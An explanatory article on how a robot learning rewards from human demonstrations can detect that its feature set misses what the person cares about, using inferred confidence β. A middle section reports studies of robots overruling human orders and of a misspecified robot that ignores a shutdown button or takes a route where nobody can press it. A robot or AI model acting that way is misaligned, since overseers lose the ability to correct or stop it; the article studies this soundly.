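# How a robot can detect that it does not know which task aspects matter to a person, before it learns the wrong task

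## A robot that cannot represent what the person wants

In reward learning, a robot infers what a person wants from what the person does, so that nobody has to code the goal. The person guides a robot arm through a task, or pushes it when it goes wrong, and the robot searches for a goal that would explain this behaviour. It considers only goals built from quantities it measures. If the person cares about something it doesn't measure, the robot may well settle on a goal the person doesn't have.

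A robot arm carries coffee from a shelf to a kitchen table. Its designer programmed it to consider three quantities: the speed of the motion, the cup's height above the table, and the cup's distance from a laptop. The owner wants the arm to keep the cup away from her body, so she takes hold of it and leads it along a path that swings wide around her. The robot has no term for distance from her body, so it has to infer what she wants from what it can measure: the path was slower than necessary, and perhaps a little higher or lower than usual. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) works through this case with a plain cup. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by much the same group, describes a version in which a woman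 pushes the arm away from herself. The push also changes the arm's distance to the table, and the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

### Features, weights and reward

A feature, written φ, is a measurable property of behaviour that a person may care about. In the 2020 example, the speed feature is the sum of squared velocities along the path, and the table feature is the sum of distances to the table. The laptop feature is zero while the cup is outside a sphere of fixed radius around the laptop, and increases as the cup moves deeper into the sphere. The robot computes each feature over a whole trajectory τ, the sequence of positions from start to finish.

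The weights θ then set how much each feature counts. With three features, the reward of a trajectory is

R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + θ₃φ₃(τ).

An owner who only wants the cup low would have a strongly negative weight on distance from the table and zeros elsewhere. Once the robot has estimated θ, it plans the trajectory with the highest reward and follows it. (Many robotics papers instead have the robot minimise cost, which is negative reward.)

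The robot's hypothesis space is the set of all rewards it can reach by changing θ. In the coffee case, this space contains every possible trade-off between speed, table and laptop. It contains no reward that depends on where the owner is standing, so the robot cannot account for the owner's position by adjusting θ.

### From behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, so the answer is rarely unique. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a robot can often perform well anyway. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but the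 behaviour it produces scores close to the expert's own under that reward.

The two kinds of teaching that matter most here are demonstrations and corrections. In a demonstration, the person shows the robot a whole trajectory, either by remote control or by moving the arm by hand while its motors only hold up its own weight. A correction is a short push on the robot while it is doing the task its own way. The model of a correction includes an extra assumption that people dislike pushing robots, so the person in the model weighs a better path against her own effort.

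Neither kind of input is ever optimal. Moving an arm with seven joints is awkward, and if the robot assumed perfect teaching, one wobble could rule out the reward the person really has. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best behaviour with a probability distribution over behaviours. In the form that robotics papers now commonly use, the person is "noisily rational", and her choices follow what physicists know as a Boltzmann distribution:

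P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β · R(τ)).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the expression by its sum over all the trajectories the person could have chosen gives the probabilities. Better trajectories are exponentially more likely, but worse ones remain possible.

β sets how strong this preference is. Suppose one path has a reward one unit higher than another. At β = 0 the two are equally likely, and the model describes someone moving at random. At β = 1 the better path is about 2.7 times as likely, and at β = 5 about 150 times. As β goes to infinity, only the best path is left. β therefore measures how consistently the person acts on the reward in the robot's model. A low β may describe a clumsy teacher, or it may equally describe a careful one acting on a reward the robot cannot represent. This is why Bobu and colleagues infer β instead of setting it in advance.

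Doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so β is meaningful only once the scale of θ is fixed. Bobu and colleagues fix it by considering only weight vectors of length one.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that psychologists, economists and AI researchers all use the Boltzmann model of human choice, and they also derive it. Suppose a person settles for good enough, so that on average her choice falls short of the best reward by some fixed amount. The Boltzmann model is the distribution that assumes nothing further about her (the one with maximum entropy), and a larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. This derivation makes the model a sensible default, but it is not evidence that any particular person behaves that way.

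The same paper treats both demonstrations and corrections as choices from a set of options. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown, and for a correction, they are all the pushes she could have given. The robot turns each push into a trajectory by smoothly bending its planned path. Nobody lists these options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may assume the wrong set and so learn a worse reward.

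The robot can use this model to apply Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each θ, multiplies it by the probability that a person with those weights would have done what this person did, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes this kind of reward learning as well studied in domains where the right features are known beforehand. In the coffee case, they are not known beforehand.

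### Written lists and learned representations

The representation is the set of aspects a robot can tell apart and learn preferences about. Traditionally an engineer writes it by hand, as in the kitchen example. With a short list, the robot can learn a lot from a few demonstrations because it has only three weights to estimate. But the engineer has to anticipate every aspect that might matter, without having met the people or seen their homes. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, call such lists impossible to specify exhaustively.

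Giving the robot a much longer list of features helps, but only partly. Language models can easily generate such a list, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) includes them among the ordinary sources of features. But the robot must estimate a weight for each added feature from the same few demonstrations, and irrelevant features can correlate with the person's behaviour by chance. The longer list can also still omit something that matters to the person.

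Instead of relying on a list, a neural network can take in camera images or other raw sensor data and learn directly from the teaching, forming its own internal representation. The owner's body appears in the image, so in principle nothing is missing, but the network's output may not come to depend on her distance from the cup. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a review of over 100 papers, that such networks are prone to pick up spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere.

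In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot policy (a network that maps images and instructions to movements) on two batches of data. One batch paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they gave the robot instruction D with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out C. The policy had come to rely on the viewpoint, which predicted the right movement during training as well as the instruction did. This policy copies actions rather than learning a reward, but a learned reward can have the same fault.

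*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) states that training on large robot datasets reduces this problem only when the data contain the relevant variation. If the coffee drinker always stands next to her laptop, the robot cannot tell "away from me" from "away from the laptop", even after a thousand demonstrations.

Hand-written lists leave out some task aspects, and learned representations can capture the wrong ones. Bobu and colleagues argued more generally in 2018 that any model will eventually fail to capture the motive behind some human action. They accept that richer models are worth building, but argue that a robot will still need a way to cope with the cases its model misses.

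### Representation misalignment

Representation misalignment occurs when a person's preferences depend on an aspect that the robot's representation lacks or captures wrongly. The coffee case is the simplest kind, in which the aspect is missing. A robot may also have the aspect at the wrong level of generality. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* gives the example of a robot that tracks distance to the laptop when the person means electronic devices in general. The paper also counts superfluous features as misalignment. These do less harm than a missing feature, because the robot can still learn the right weights if the teaching is varied enough, which it cannot do when a feature is missing.

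The 2024 review turns the idea into a formula. Write φ_H for the person's representation of a situation and φ_R for the robot's. The alignment between them is

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R).

The sum runs over all possible situations. F is a linear map, so the first term measures how closely the best weighted sums of the robot's features can reproduce the person's representation. The second term subtracts a penalty for each dimension of the robot's representation, and λ sets the size of that penalty. In the kitchen example, no weighted sum of speed, table distance and laptop distance gives the distance to the owner's body across all the places she might stand, so a large error remains and alignment is low.

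This definition is useful mostly because it describes a good representation without reference to any single task. A robot could not use it as a test, though, because the robot would need φ_H, which is in the owner's head. Bobu and colleagues say they offer no practical way to solve the optimisation. They also claim that robot and human representations will be misaligned more often than not, but they support this with argument (too many possible aspects, too little data), not a count of cases. Outside robotics, "representational alignment" has a wider meaning. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) use it in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* to mean the extent to which the internal representations of any two information-processing systems, including brains, agree.

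### Noticing before learning

The robot cannot inspect the person's representation, so it has to detect the mismatch from indirect signs. In 2022, Bobu and Peng set the goal that a robot should "know when it does not know" which aspects of a task a person cares about, before it starts learning the task incorrectly.

The robot can examine a demonstration or a push for signs of a missing aspect before using that input to update θ. It can hardly detect one earlier, because it has little evidence until the person has done something.

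If the robot notices in time that an aspect is missing, it can extend its representation or learn a new one before it works out the weights. Otherwise, it uses the owner's demonstrations to find the best trade-off between speed, distance from the table and distance from the laptop, which is still wrong because it ignores distance from her body. When she sees the cup travelling low over the table and pushes again, the robot interprets the new push using the same three aspects. An extended representation is also useful in later tasks, because distance from her body will matter when the arm carries soup or a knife, whereas a weight fitted to one coffee run may be of little use the next day.

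In 2026, Merker and colleagues studied a closely related problem. The robot represents the laptop and the person cares about it, but her demonstrations pass the laptop at many different distances because she was busy keeping the cup upright. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on their diagnosis and has the robot ask her to choose between candidate behaviours.

The 2024 review distinguishes detection by the robot from detection by the person. The robot can measure its own uncertainty, using either a Bayesian estimate of how well its representation explains the input or the disagreement among several neural networks. But a sloppy demonstration and an unrepresented preference can look alike to the robot, while the person can tell them apart because she knows what she wants. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* assumes that the person watches the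 robot, spots the mismatch and says what is wrong in ordinary language.

But a person usually sees only what the robot does, which seldom reveals why it failed. The owner can see that the cup is passing too close to her, but not whether the robot gives too little weight to the cup's distance from her or has no measure of that distance at all. Bobu and colleagues therefore want tools that let people inspect and correct a robot's representation before the robot goes into use, particularly when it would be unacceptable to wait for a mistake, as with a self-driving car.

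## Why ordinary uncertainty does not reveal a missing task aspect

A robot that learns by Bayes' rule keeps a probability for every weight vector θ in its hypothesis space. These probabilities often don't reveal a missing aspect. The robot can become almost certain of a θ that explains its owner's behaviour very badly, as long as every other θ explains it worse. So even when her demonstrations make little sense in terms of speed, table and laptop, the robot may not be unsure enough to slow down or ask.

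Bobu and colleagues argued in 2020 that asking which hypothesis is correct is different from asking whether any of them is. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which keeps a full probability distribution over rewards, addresses only the first question. The probabilities must add up to one whatever the person did, and the robot has set none aside for the possibility that all its hypotheses are wrong.

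### What inverse reward design can and cannot catch

Inverse reward design is a good test of what uncertainty about rewards can do, because it is meant to protect a robot from what its designer forgot. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who writes a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive through it.

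Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about the reward she really wants. Write θ̃ for the weights she wrote down and θ* for the weights she has in mind. The model is

P(θ̃ | θ*) ∝ exp(β · E[R*(τ)]),

where R* is the reward under θ*, and the average E runs over the trajectories that θ̃ would produce in the environment she designed it for. In other words, she probably wrote a reward that works well there. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a distribution over θ*. Since the training environment contains no lava, every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour in it. The written reward is therefore no evidence about that weight, which stays as uncertain as it was in the prior. The robot then draws several candidate θ from the distribution and plans for the worst of them, so it steers around the lava.

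Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps also had 5 percent lava. The robot ran into lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. In a harder version, no feature marked lava. Each terrain type produced 50 noisy readings, and the designer's reward was a weighted sum of them. The robot still avoided lava, but it did worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only classes were target, grass and dirt, because the classifier had to label each lava cell as one of these before the robot could evaluate it.

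So uncertainty can expose an aspect that the designer forgot to weigh, provided the robot can express it. The 50 readings differed enough on lava that some weightings penalised it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't expect the method to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighting of the three would be adequate. The coffee robot is in the same position with its three features.

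### Becoming certain of the wrong reward

Suppose the arm can bring the coffee along three paths. The table cost of a path rises with the cup's height above the table, and the laptop cost rises as the cup gets closer to the laptop. The robot starts with a probability of one half for each of two hypotheses, that the owner cares only about the table and that she cares only about the laptop. Its designer has set β to 10, which assumes a careful teacher. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a path is exp(−10 · cost), divided by the sum of that expression over all three paths.

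| Path | Table cost | Laptop cost | Probability under "only table" | Probability under "only laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 99.98% | 0.005% |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.005% | 99.96% |
| x₃ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.012% | 0.034% |

The owner picks x₃ because it is farthest from her body. This choice is very unlikely under both hypotheses, with a probability of about 1 in 8,100 under "only table" and 1 in 3,000 under "only laptop". But Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of these probabilities, about 2.7 to 1, so the robot now gives "only laptop" a probability of 73 percent. If she shows it the same path five times, the ratio grows to about 148 to 1, and the robot is 99 percent sure of "only laptop".

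Under "only laptop", the probability of seeing x₃ five times in a row is about 4 in a billion billion. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one removes this number from the result. (A robot that inferred β from the same five choices would lower it towards zero instead.)

Bobu and colleagues have measured this unintended learning on a real arm, and a general result about misspecified models explains it. A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses is the true source of the data. The result uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the data. It is the average log of the ratio between an outcome's true probability and its probability under the hypothesis, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. The owner always chooses x₃, so its true probability is 1 and the divergence is −log P(x₃), which is 8.0 for "only laptop" and 9.0 for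 "only table". Each demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of "only laptop" by e raised to the difference, or about 2.7. The robot would also have reached 99 percent after five demonstrations if the divergences had been 108 and 109, because the update depends only on their difference.

As data accumulate, the posterior (the distribution that Bayes' rule produces) usually concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a particular set of hypotheses, which may contain more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved concentration at the closest hypothesis for models that may have infinitely many dimensions. Their result requires independent observations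 from one fixed distribution, a closest hypothesis with finite divergence from that distribution, a prior that gives some probability to every small neighbourhood of that hypothesis, and a hypothesis space that is not too complex. It also requires certain averages of likelihood ratios to be finite. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show with counterexamples that the condition on the prior is not enough by itself.

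Most of these conditions are easy to satisfy for a robot that compares a finite grid of weight vectors on a finite set of paths. The Boltzmann model never gives a path zero probability, so the divergence stays finite. With continuous weights and a fixed β, the model belongs to the exponential family, and *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) found that such models behave well under mild assumptions. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) covers misspecified models whose log-likelihood is concave in the parameters. In results of this type, the posterior approaches a narrow bell curve, here around the best-fitting but wrong θ. The Boltzmann model fits Brunel's setting if θ can be any vector, but not if θ must have length one.

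Independence is harder to defend. Someone who repeats a demonstration may well repeat its accidental features, and each push depends on what the robot did after the previous one. Ramamoorthi and colleagues extend their results to observations that are independent but come from different distributions, as when the cup starts from a new place each time, but they call this extension preliminary. For a robot in a kitchen, the theorem is a reasonable guide to what will happen, but not a guarantee.

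Ties are the other exception. If x₃ had a cost of 0.9 under both hypotheses, they would fit equally badly, and the robot would stay at fifty-fifty no matter how often the owner chose x₃. Berk's 1966 paper includes an example in which the posterior never converges.

A robot can stay unsure even when its hypotheses include the right goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for a robot that watches a person act. Suppose exactly one action is best for the person's goal, while that action and one other are tied for best under a rival goal. Even if she acts perfectly, seeing her action once raises the robot's confidence in her actual goal only from 50 to 67 percent. The robot's level of certainty is therefore weak evidence about whether its hypotheses are missing an aspect.

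### Why the robot stops asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to dealing with badly specified rewards. To decide whether a question is worth the interruption, a robot can estimate how well it would do if it acted now and how well it would do if it had the answer first. It bases both estimates on its own hypotheses about what the person wants.

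In the coffee example, suppose the robot can ask "table or laptop?" and trust the answer. Before any demonstration, its best path has an expected loss of 0.5. The answer would reduce this to zero, so the question is worth 0.5. After one demonstration of x₃ the question is worth 0.27, and after five, 0.007. If bothering the owner counts as a loss of 0.01, the robot stops asking at the fifth demonstration and carries the cup along x₂, the best path for the laptop, however close that path comes to her.

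The question was also wrong from the start, since neither answer is true. "Do you care about something else?" would have been much better, but the robot assigns zero probability to a yes. It therefore computes that asking has zero value, both before the first demonstration and after the fifth. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to inverse reward design, keeps the assumption that the true reward lies in the space the robot infers over. Better questions within that space help the robot choose between its hypotheses, but they do not reveal an aspect that is missing from all of them.

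### When the robot overrules an order

The same reasoning applies when the person gives an order without waiting for a question. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a person who tells a robot at every step which of ten actions to take. The robot uses the orders to estimate θ, then takes the best action under its estimate, which may differ from the one ordered. When the robot's model is right, some disobedience helps the person, because people make mistakes and a robot that has worked out what they want can avoid carrying out mistaken orders.

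Milli and colleagues then removed features from the robot's model. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and could earn less reward than a robot that followed every order. The coffee example helps explain this, because the robot treats an order that depends on a missing feature as a mistake and overrules it. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and in the long run it still achieved the largest possible gain in reward over blind obedience.

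*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) applies this to orders to shut down. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and others had already shown that such a robot can have a reason to let a person switch it off, because the order carries information about the reward. Carey asks what happens if the formula in which the robot uses θ is wrong.

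In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, while a safe one is worth 1. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The risky action then looks better to the robot whether θ is 0 or 1, so an order can change its estimate of θ but can't make it obey. In the 5 percent of cases where θ is 1 and the sign is wrong, the person loses 50. This reduces the expected value of the game by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever she orders. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respond to it.

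Hard-coding the robot to shut down when told to helps, and Carey calculates that it raises the expected value to 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which nobody can press the button, the faulty robot takes it, and the game becomes a losing one again. The probabilities are invented, and a sign error is a cruder fault than a missing feature. But for the coffee robot too, information has no value when all its hypotheses recommend the same action.

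Milli and colleagues also proposed an early test for missing features. Unlike the posterior, it checks whether any hypothesis fits. The test uses maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the observed orders most probable. If very large weights are allowed, a robot that estimates θ from a single order will follow that order whenever some θ makes it the best action. For a limited number of rounds, the robot obeys every order, estimates θ from that order alone, and checks whether the ordered action comes out best. If this check fails too often, the robot probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts acting on its estimate of θ.

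When the test used ten orders, this robot did better than the robot without the test if features were missing, and just as well if none were. The test also works with the wrong β, because that only scales the estimated weights and doesn't change the best action. These results come from simulations with random features in each round and a person who followed the Boltzmann model exactly.

The test works only if the person gives an order that no θ can justify, which may never happen. If ten actions have random values on nine or more features, each action is the best one under some θ. A robot with nine of the person's ten features would therefore always pass the test.

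Carey found a different gap, which arises when the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. If the person keeps choosing the good one, the robot predicts her choice perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad one forever. In the kitchen, two paths can have the same speed, height and distance from the laptop while one passes much closer to the owner. When she demonstrates the path farther from her, the robot sees the behaviour it expected. No check that describes her behaviour using only those three features can detect the problem.

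### A larger hypothesis space

An obvious response is to give the robot more features. Milli and colleagues recommend this because extra features did far less harm than missing ones in their simulations. The lava experiments also support it. The robot stayed safe because its 50 raw readings let it represent a penalty nobody had thought of.

Adding features makes the problem rarer, but something will always be left out. Carey points out that uncertainty could guarantee a robot's obedience only if that uncertainty covered everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, which would need to be free of bugs and leave room for whatever turns out to matter later.

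A larger hypothesis space also contains more wrong explanations. Let the weights in the coffee example be negative as well as positive, with θ of length one. The robot can now suppose that the owner wants the cup high above the table and near the laptop, and this hypothesis gives x₃ a probability of about 99 percent. For the moment, the robot does what she wants. But when she moves the laptop to the other end of the table, the robot carries the cup near the laptop's new position. Her next demonstration, which still passes wide of her body but is nowhere near the laptop, is the first sign that the explanation was false. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of their approach, because the more a hypothesis space can express, the more input a robot needs before no single hypothesis can explain all of it.

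## Scoring how well a demonstration can be explained

In the three-path example, the robot became sure of "only laptop" because its designer had fixed β at 10, which made it treat the owner as a careful teacher whatever she did. A robot that estimates β along with θ can instead conclude that no θ in its hypothesis space explains her path well. Roboticists first used β in this way to keep small drones away from pedestrians.

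### Predicting where a pedestrian will walk

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a drone that must cross a room where a person is walking. The drone predicts her steps with the Boltzmann model, assuming that she has a goal and prefers short routes to it. Suppose the goal is three metres straight ahead of her and she takes a one-metre step. Her whole route is three metres long if she steps straight ahead and about 4.2 metres if she steps sideways. Under the model, the straight step is about 110,000 times as likely as the sideways one when β is 10, but only about 6 percent more likely when β is 0.05.

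Now suppose she steps sideways to avoid a coffee spill that isn't on the drone's map. Her step is sensible, but the drone's model doesn't account for the spill. Fisac and colleagues therefore call β "model confidence" instead of the traditional "rationality coefficient", which would imply that she had become irrational. They use β to track how well the model currently describes the person.

The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each step. While she walks straight to her goal, the high values become more probable and the drone predicts a narrow path. If she turns aside, probability shifts to the low values and the predicted positions spread out. The drone then leaves her more room, because it accepts only plans with an estimated collision probability of at most 1 percent. Between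 observations it also moves the probabilities slightly back towards equal, so older steps count for less and someone who has passed the spill can soon look predictable again.

If the drone doesn't know which of several goals she is heading for, it keeps a probability for every combination of goal and β. It can then be confident while she walks to one of those goals and become cautious when she heads somewhere else.

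To test this, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to three simulated drones. One inferred β, and the other two had it fixed at 0.05 and 10. When the drones' model was complete, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a spill missing from the model, the drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its target soonest, while the other two came closer to the people. In a third set-up, people walked to two goals the drones knew and then to one they didn't. All three drones kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster.

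The recorded walkers could not react to the drone. The experiment also doesn't show how well a moderate fixed β would have done, because 0.05 and 10 are extreme settings. In *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) analysed the method's safety in more detail and flew a small drone in the same space as a real pedestrian. The approach is still in use, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) is about speeding up this kind of prediction.

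### Inferring β and θ together

A drone with a poor model of a pedestrian can fly a wider detour, but a robot arm that is learning a task may adopt the wrong goal and keep it. Bobu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the robot should ideally infer β and θ together, but they found this too slow for a robot that has to respond to a push while it moves. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues inferred both together from demonstrations, where the robot does not have to respond immediately.

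The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), which is a probability for every pair of a weight vector and a β value. When the person demonstrates a trajectory τ, the new belief is

b′(θ, β) = P(τ | θ, β) · b(θ, β) / Σ P(τ | θ̄, β̄) · b(θ̄, β̄).

P(τ | θ, β) is the Boltzmann probability of the trajectory, and the sum runs over all pairs (θ̄, β̄). The robot sums b′ over all values of β to find the probability of a particular θ. Bobu and colleagues call the inferred β situational confidence, because it measures how well a hypothesis accounts for what this person did in this situation.

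In the three-path example, β is either 0 or 10, and each of the four pairs has a starting probability of 25 percent. Path x₂ is best for the laptop, but the owner chooses x₃ because it is farthest from her body.

| Hypothesis | β | Probability of x₃ under this pair | Belief after one x₃ | Belief after one x₂ instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only table | 0 | 33.3% | 49.97% | 20.0% |
| Only laptop | 0 | 33.3% | 49.97% | 20.0% |
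| Only table | 10 | 0.012% | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| Only laptop | 10 | 0.034% | 0.05% | 60.0% |

After a single demonstration of x₃, the robot assigns 99.9 percent probability to β = 0. The two weight hypotheses stay almost exactly 50:50, because at β = 0 every path is equally likely whatever the weights are, so the demonstration gives no evidence about θ. Five demonstrations of x₃ only raise the probability of β = 0 further, whereas they made the robot with a fixed β almost certain of "only laptop".

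β = 0 gives the robot somewhere to put its belief when none of its weights fit. The rule from the previous section still holds, and the posterior still moves to the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. But random choice has a divergence of only 1.1 from the owner's behaviour, compared with 8.0 for "only laptop" and 9.0 for "only table" at β = 10. Random choice is also a false description of her, since she picks x₃ every time. It is just much less wrong than the other two.

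The last column of the table shows that the robot can still learn. If the owner does care about the laptop and picks x₂, the probability of "only laptop" with β = 10 rises to 60 percent, and the total for "only laptop" rises to 80 percent. The robot gains confidence more slowly here than it loses it after x₃, because there are only three paths. Someone choosing at random would pick x₂ a third of the time, so someone who always chooses perfectly is only three times as likely to pick it. After five demonstrations of x₂, the robot is 99 percent sure of the right weights and the high β.

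The β that best fits a demonstration under a given θ depends on how its cost compares with the alternatives. Write C(τ) for the cost of the demonstrated path. The slope of the log-probability is

d/dβ log P(τ | θ, β) = E_β[C] − C(τ),

where E_β[C] is the average cost of the paths the model would expect at that β. At β = 0 this is the plain average over all available paths. A β above zero therefore fits better only if the demonstration costs less than the average path. Under "only table", x₃ costs 0.9 and the average is 0.63. Under "only laptop", it costs 0.8 and the average is 0.6. The owner's path is worse than average on both counts, so the best β is 0 for both.

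Bobu concludes in *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* that if a person seems to be acting suboptimally under every hypothesis, the robot probably has the wrong representation.

### When to raise a flag

Restricting θ to length one lets the robot compare β values between hypotheses. Without that restriction, it could list "only laptop" once with a weight of 1 and β = 10, and again with a weight of 10 and β = 1. These are the same explanation, but a robot that rejected any β below 3 would accept only the first.

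Bobu and colleagues then propose a simple test. For each θ, the robot finds the most probable β. It raises a flag if all of these values are below a threshold ε:

for every θ, argmax_β b′(β | θ) < ε.

In the example, β = 0 is the most probable value under both hypotheses after x₃, so any threshold between 0 and 10 produces a flag. After x₂, β = 0 is still the most probable value under "only table", but β = 10 has a probability of 75 percent under "only laptop". This correctly prevents a flag, because the robot needs only one good explanation. However, a wrong hypothesis that happens to fit will also keep the robot from noticing a missing aspect.

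The designer still has to choose the threshold ε, and the right value depends on the units of the features, which fixing the length of θ doesn't fix. If the robot measured every cost in units a hundred times smaller, the best β would be a hundred times smaller too. Bobu and colleagues accept that β has no universal scale and suggest calibrating ε on a few simulated demonstrations. The designer could simulate some that the robot's features explain and some that they don't, then set ε between the resulting values of β.

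*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods need the designer to set β in advance. It notes that a wrong value can bias what the robot learns, and leaves inferring β from demonstrations to future work. Merker and colleagues replace the single β with a vector of values, because a person may attend to some features and neglect others.

### From three paths to a real arm

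A real arm can follow infinitely many trajectories, and the Boltzmann model requires an integral over all of them. The robot would need to compute this integral for every pair of θ and β, then integrate over all the pairs. It can't compute either integral exactly, so Bobu and colleagues approximate both.

A sum over 1,500 sampled trajectories replaces the integral over all trajectories. TrajOpt, an off-the-shelf program that plans low-cost paths without collisions, generates each sample from a random weight vector of length one. The samples are feasible and varied because each reflects a different weighting of the speed, table and laptop features.

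A grid approximates the integral over pairs of a weight vector and a β value. Each of the three weights can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Scaling the vectors to length one and removing duplicates leaves 19 weight vectors. β takes nine values from 0.01 to 100, each about three times the one before. The grid therefore has 171 cells, and the robot starts by assigning each cell the same probability.

The robot processes the demonstrations one at a time. For each of the 171 cells, it computes exp(−β · cost) for the demonstrated path, divides by the sum of the same expression over the 1,500 samples, and multiplies the cell's probability by the result. It then rescales the cells' probabilities to add up to one. Choosing at random would give each path a probability of only 1 in 1,500, so one good demonstration can be much stronger evidence for a higher β than in the three-path example.

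Bobu and colleagues say they chose the simplest workable approximations for this procedure and don't count them as a contribution. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for how they sample trajectories, but they report that it works well in practice. They suggest importance sampling, which corrects for uneven sampling, as a possible replacement.

The choice of samples affects β because the robot compares the person's demonstration with the samples' average cost. The planner optimised every sample for something the robot knows about, so this average is low. Adding many clumsy paths would raise it and give the same demonstration a higher β. A designer who changes the samples would therefore have to recalibrate the threshold.

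The grid grows quickly as features are added. With ten features instead of three, the same scheme would produce about 58,000 weight vectors and more than half a million cells. Inferring β accounts for little of this growth, since it only multiplies the number of weight vectors by nine. For larger problems, Bobu and colleagues recommend either sampling from the belief or using only the most likely estimate.

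They also allow only weights of zero or more, because of the features they chose and what their planner could handle. This makes a missing aspect easier to detect by ruling out false explanations, like the one with negative weights that fitted x₃ almost perfectly.

### Two clear cases with twelve people

Bobu and colleagues first checked the method on single demonstrations. When the planner produced a perfect path that stayed close to the table, the robot gave the most probability to the right weights and the highest β. The robot also favored the right weights after a real person demonstrated the same preference, but with a somewhat lower β and less certainty. The planner then produced a perfect path that kept the cup away from a person's body, a preference the robot could not represent. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all 19 weight vectors, at the lowest β values. Because the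 path was perfect, the low β came entirely from the missing feature.

For the main study, the researchers recruited 12 people to guide a JACO, a robot arm with seven joints. Each person practised before recording began. The task was to move a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard to a point just above a table, passing across a laptop. The researchers told the participants what to care about and ran the inference afterwards. In every case, the robot's model included only the three features of the coffee example.

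In the first clear case, participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights, which were entirely on the laptop. In the researchers' example demonstration, β peaked at 100, the top of the grid.

The other two demonstrations came too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all 12, it still found the right weights, but the most probable β was about 1. A few poor demonstrations can greatly lower the estimate of β because a high β makes even small mistakes very unlikely. A path that scores 0.1 worse than the best one is about 22,000 times less likely at β = 100, but only about 1.1 times less likely at β = 1. The robot also became more certain of the weights θ than it had been after the single good demonstration, even though its estimate of how well they explained the behaviour fell. A robot with a fixed β would have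 registered only the increase in certainty.

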